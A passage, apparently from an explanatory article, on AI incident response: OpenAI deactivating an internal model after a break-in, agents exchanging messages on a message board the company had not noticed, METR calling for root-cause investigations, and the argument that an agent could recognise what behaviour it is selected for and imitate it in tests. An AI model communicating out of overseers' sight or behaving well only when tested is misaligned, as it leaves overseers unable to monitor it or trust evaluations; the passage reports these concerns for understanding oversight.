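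Designers can also shut down a model or slow development, whereas an animal with cancer cannot suspend cell division while it repairs its immune system. After the break-in, OpenAI deactivated the internal model, and Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* reports that the company slowed its development of frontier models while it strengthened its safeguards.

These tools work only if people find the cause of a problem. In early July, OpenAI replaced an internal system after heavy traffic from agents caused an outage. The replacement erased an earlier message board that, according to Anderson, the company had not noticed. New agents started running on July 7 and were exchanging messages again within a day. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents and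 investigate how training and deployment produced the worst of them.

Inspection may also become less informative as models grow more complex. Boudry accepts that people will probably have to judge AI systems by their behaviour without understanding their internal workings, and points out that dog breeders did the same for thousands of years. But an AI agent, unlike a dog, might be able to work out which behaviour it is being selected for and imitate it, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of what it will do later.
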